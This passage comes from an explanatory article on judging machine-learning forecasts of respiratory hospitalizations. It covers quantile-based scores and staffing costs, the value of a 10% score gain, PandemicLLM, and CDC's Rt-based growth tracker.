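An agency could change the validation dates to include the start of earlier waves. But scoring programs only on weeks when admissions turned out to rise would favor a program that always predicts a rise. The agency should instead use dates when admissions were already rising as the forecast came due, whether or not the rise continued.

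### What a 10% better score is worth to a hospital

*Forecasting severe respiratory disease hospitalizations using machine learning algorithms* points out that a surge can force hospitals to cancel elective admissions at short notice. But ERA's 10% lead over the ensemble has practical value only if someone acts differently because of it.

Suppose a hospital is deciding how many beds to staff. Each staffed bed that it doesn't need costs 1 unit, and each bed it lacks costs 9. Staffing one more bed pays off as long as the chance of needing it is above one in ten, so the hospital should staff up to the 0.9 quantile of its forecast. In general, the right quantile level is

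$$\tau = \frac{\text{cost of a missing bed}}{\text{cost of a missing bed} + \text{cost of a spare bed}}$$

The WIS is the average of 23 quantile scores. The score for the 0.9 quantile penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, which matches a hospital for which a missing bed costs nine times as much as a spare one. A 10% lower WIS therefore means a 10% lower average loss across 23 imaginary hospitals, each with a different cost ratio but the same total of the two costs. A real hospital has only one cost ratio, so it could gain much more than 10%, or nothing. For instance, improvements in the 0.1 quantile help only a hospital for which a spare bed costs nine times as much as a missing one.

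A narrower forecast can also save money in most weeks and lose it in the worst one. If forecast A's 0.9 quantile is 60 patients and forecast B's is 57, these are the hospital's losses:

| Patients who arrive | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 7 |
| 65 | 45 | 72 |

B's loss is 3 units lower than A's in the quiet week and 27 units higher in the busy one. If these were the only two outcomes, B would be the better choice only if fewer than a tenth of weeks were busy. A test in a quiet month would favor B.

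For a single hospital, the difference between two state forecasts is often smaller than the chance variation in its admissions. If a state expects 120 admissions and a hospital usually gets 5% of them, the hospital should expect six. Chance alone will typically move that number up or down by two or three. ERA's season-long lead of three points of WIS is equivalent to three admissions in the state, or 0.15 at this hospital.

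The uncertainty in national forecasts is also large compared with a 10% gain. In CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), the ensemble predicted about 3,600 admissions for the week ending 24 October 2026, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. Narrowing that interval by 10% on each side of the median would give roughly 2,600 to 5,600. A plan that suits one range would probably suit the other.

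A 10% better average score will seldom change what one hospital does. It is more likely to matter to a state or federal agency that distributes staff or supplies among many hospitals, because chance differences between hospitals partly cancel out and small savings add up. An agency could check by writing down its decision rule, applying it to last season's forecasts from both models, counting the weeks in which the resulting actions differed, and comparing their costs.

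Automated model-writing might help hospitals more if it optimized something other than the WIS. A research group is unlikely to write a separate model for every hospital's costs, but a search can minimize any loss the user specifies, including the staffing losses above. Local data may also help. One Health Trust's *Machine Learning Driven COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* describes a neural network that had 34 to 37% less error than existing tools and that the researchers also adapted to local data in a hospital setting. But a search for one hospital would have far fewer admissions to learn from and could more easily fit noise.

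### Other systems and CDC's trend tool

Forecasters used automation before ERA. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, tries standard methods on a dataset and keeps what works best. ERA can also rewrite the rest of the program, including the code that prepares the data.

In PandemicLLM, the language model makes each prediction itself instead of writing a forecasting program, so an epidemiologist has no short program to read. According to Doctor Penguin, a newsletter on medical AI, PandemicLLM's developers trained LLaMA2 to sort hospitalization trends into five classes, from substantial decrease to substantial increase. In tests covering 50 states and 19 months, it consistently outperformed the CDC ensemble. It can use written information and genomic data on new variants. But five classes give a hospital less information for planning than 23 quantiles.

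*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to predict when an outbreak will start, combining Google search trends with epidemiological data. Predicting the start is closer to what hospitals need at the beginning of a wave, when forecasts of weekly counts are least accurate.

CDC introduced a tool for detecting growth in early October 2026. It mainly estimates what is happening now, although news reports describe it as predicting outbreaks. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024, since updated) explains the method. CDC uses daily emergency department visits to estimate $R_t$, the average number of people each infectious person infects. It then calculates the probability that $R_t$ is above 1, which would mean that infections are growing. The map now shows results for Health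 Service Areas (groups of counties) as well as states.

CDC claims that the tool identifies state peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches and community peaks up to a week and a half earlier, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). Earlier detection is plausible because infections start to fall before hospital admissions do. A planner would also need to know how often the tool signals a peak too soon.

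CDC's respiratory virus tracker shows whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking, but not how large it is, so a hospital can't use it to decide how many beds to staff. Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*, reported an 84% probability that COVID-19 was growing in Missouri, which CDC labels "likely growing". For influenza the probability was over 99%, yet only 34 people in the state had entered hospital with influenza in the first week of October.

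It could still help a hospital judge how far to trust a forecast. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes an analysis with partners in New Mexico in which $R_t$ estimates were a reliable early indicator of rising COVID-19 transmission when used with other measures. If a forecast of admissions is flat while the probability of growth is high and rising, the hospital has reason to plan for the upper end of the forecast's range.
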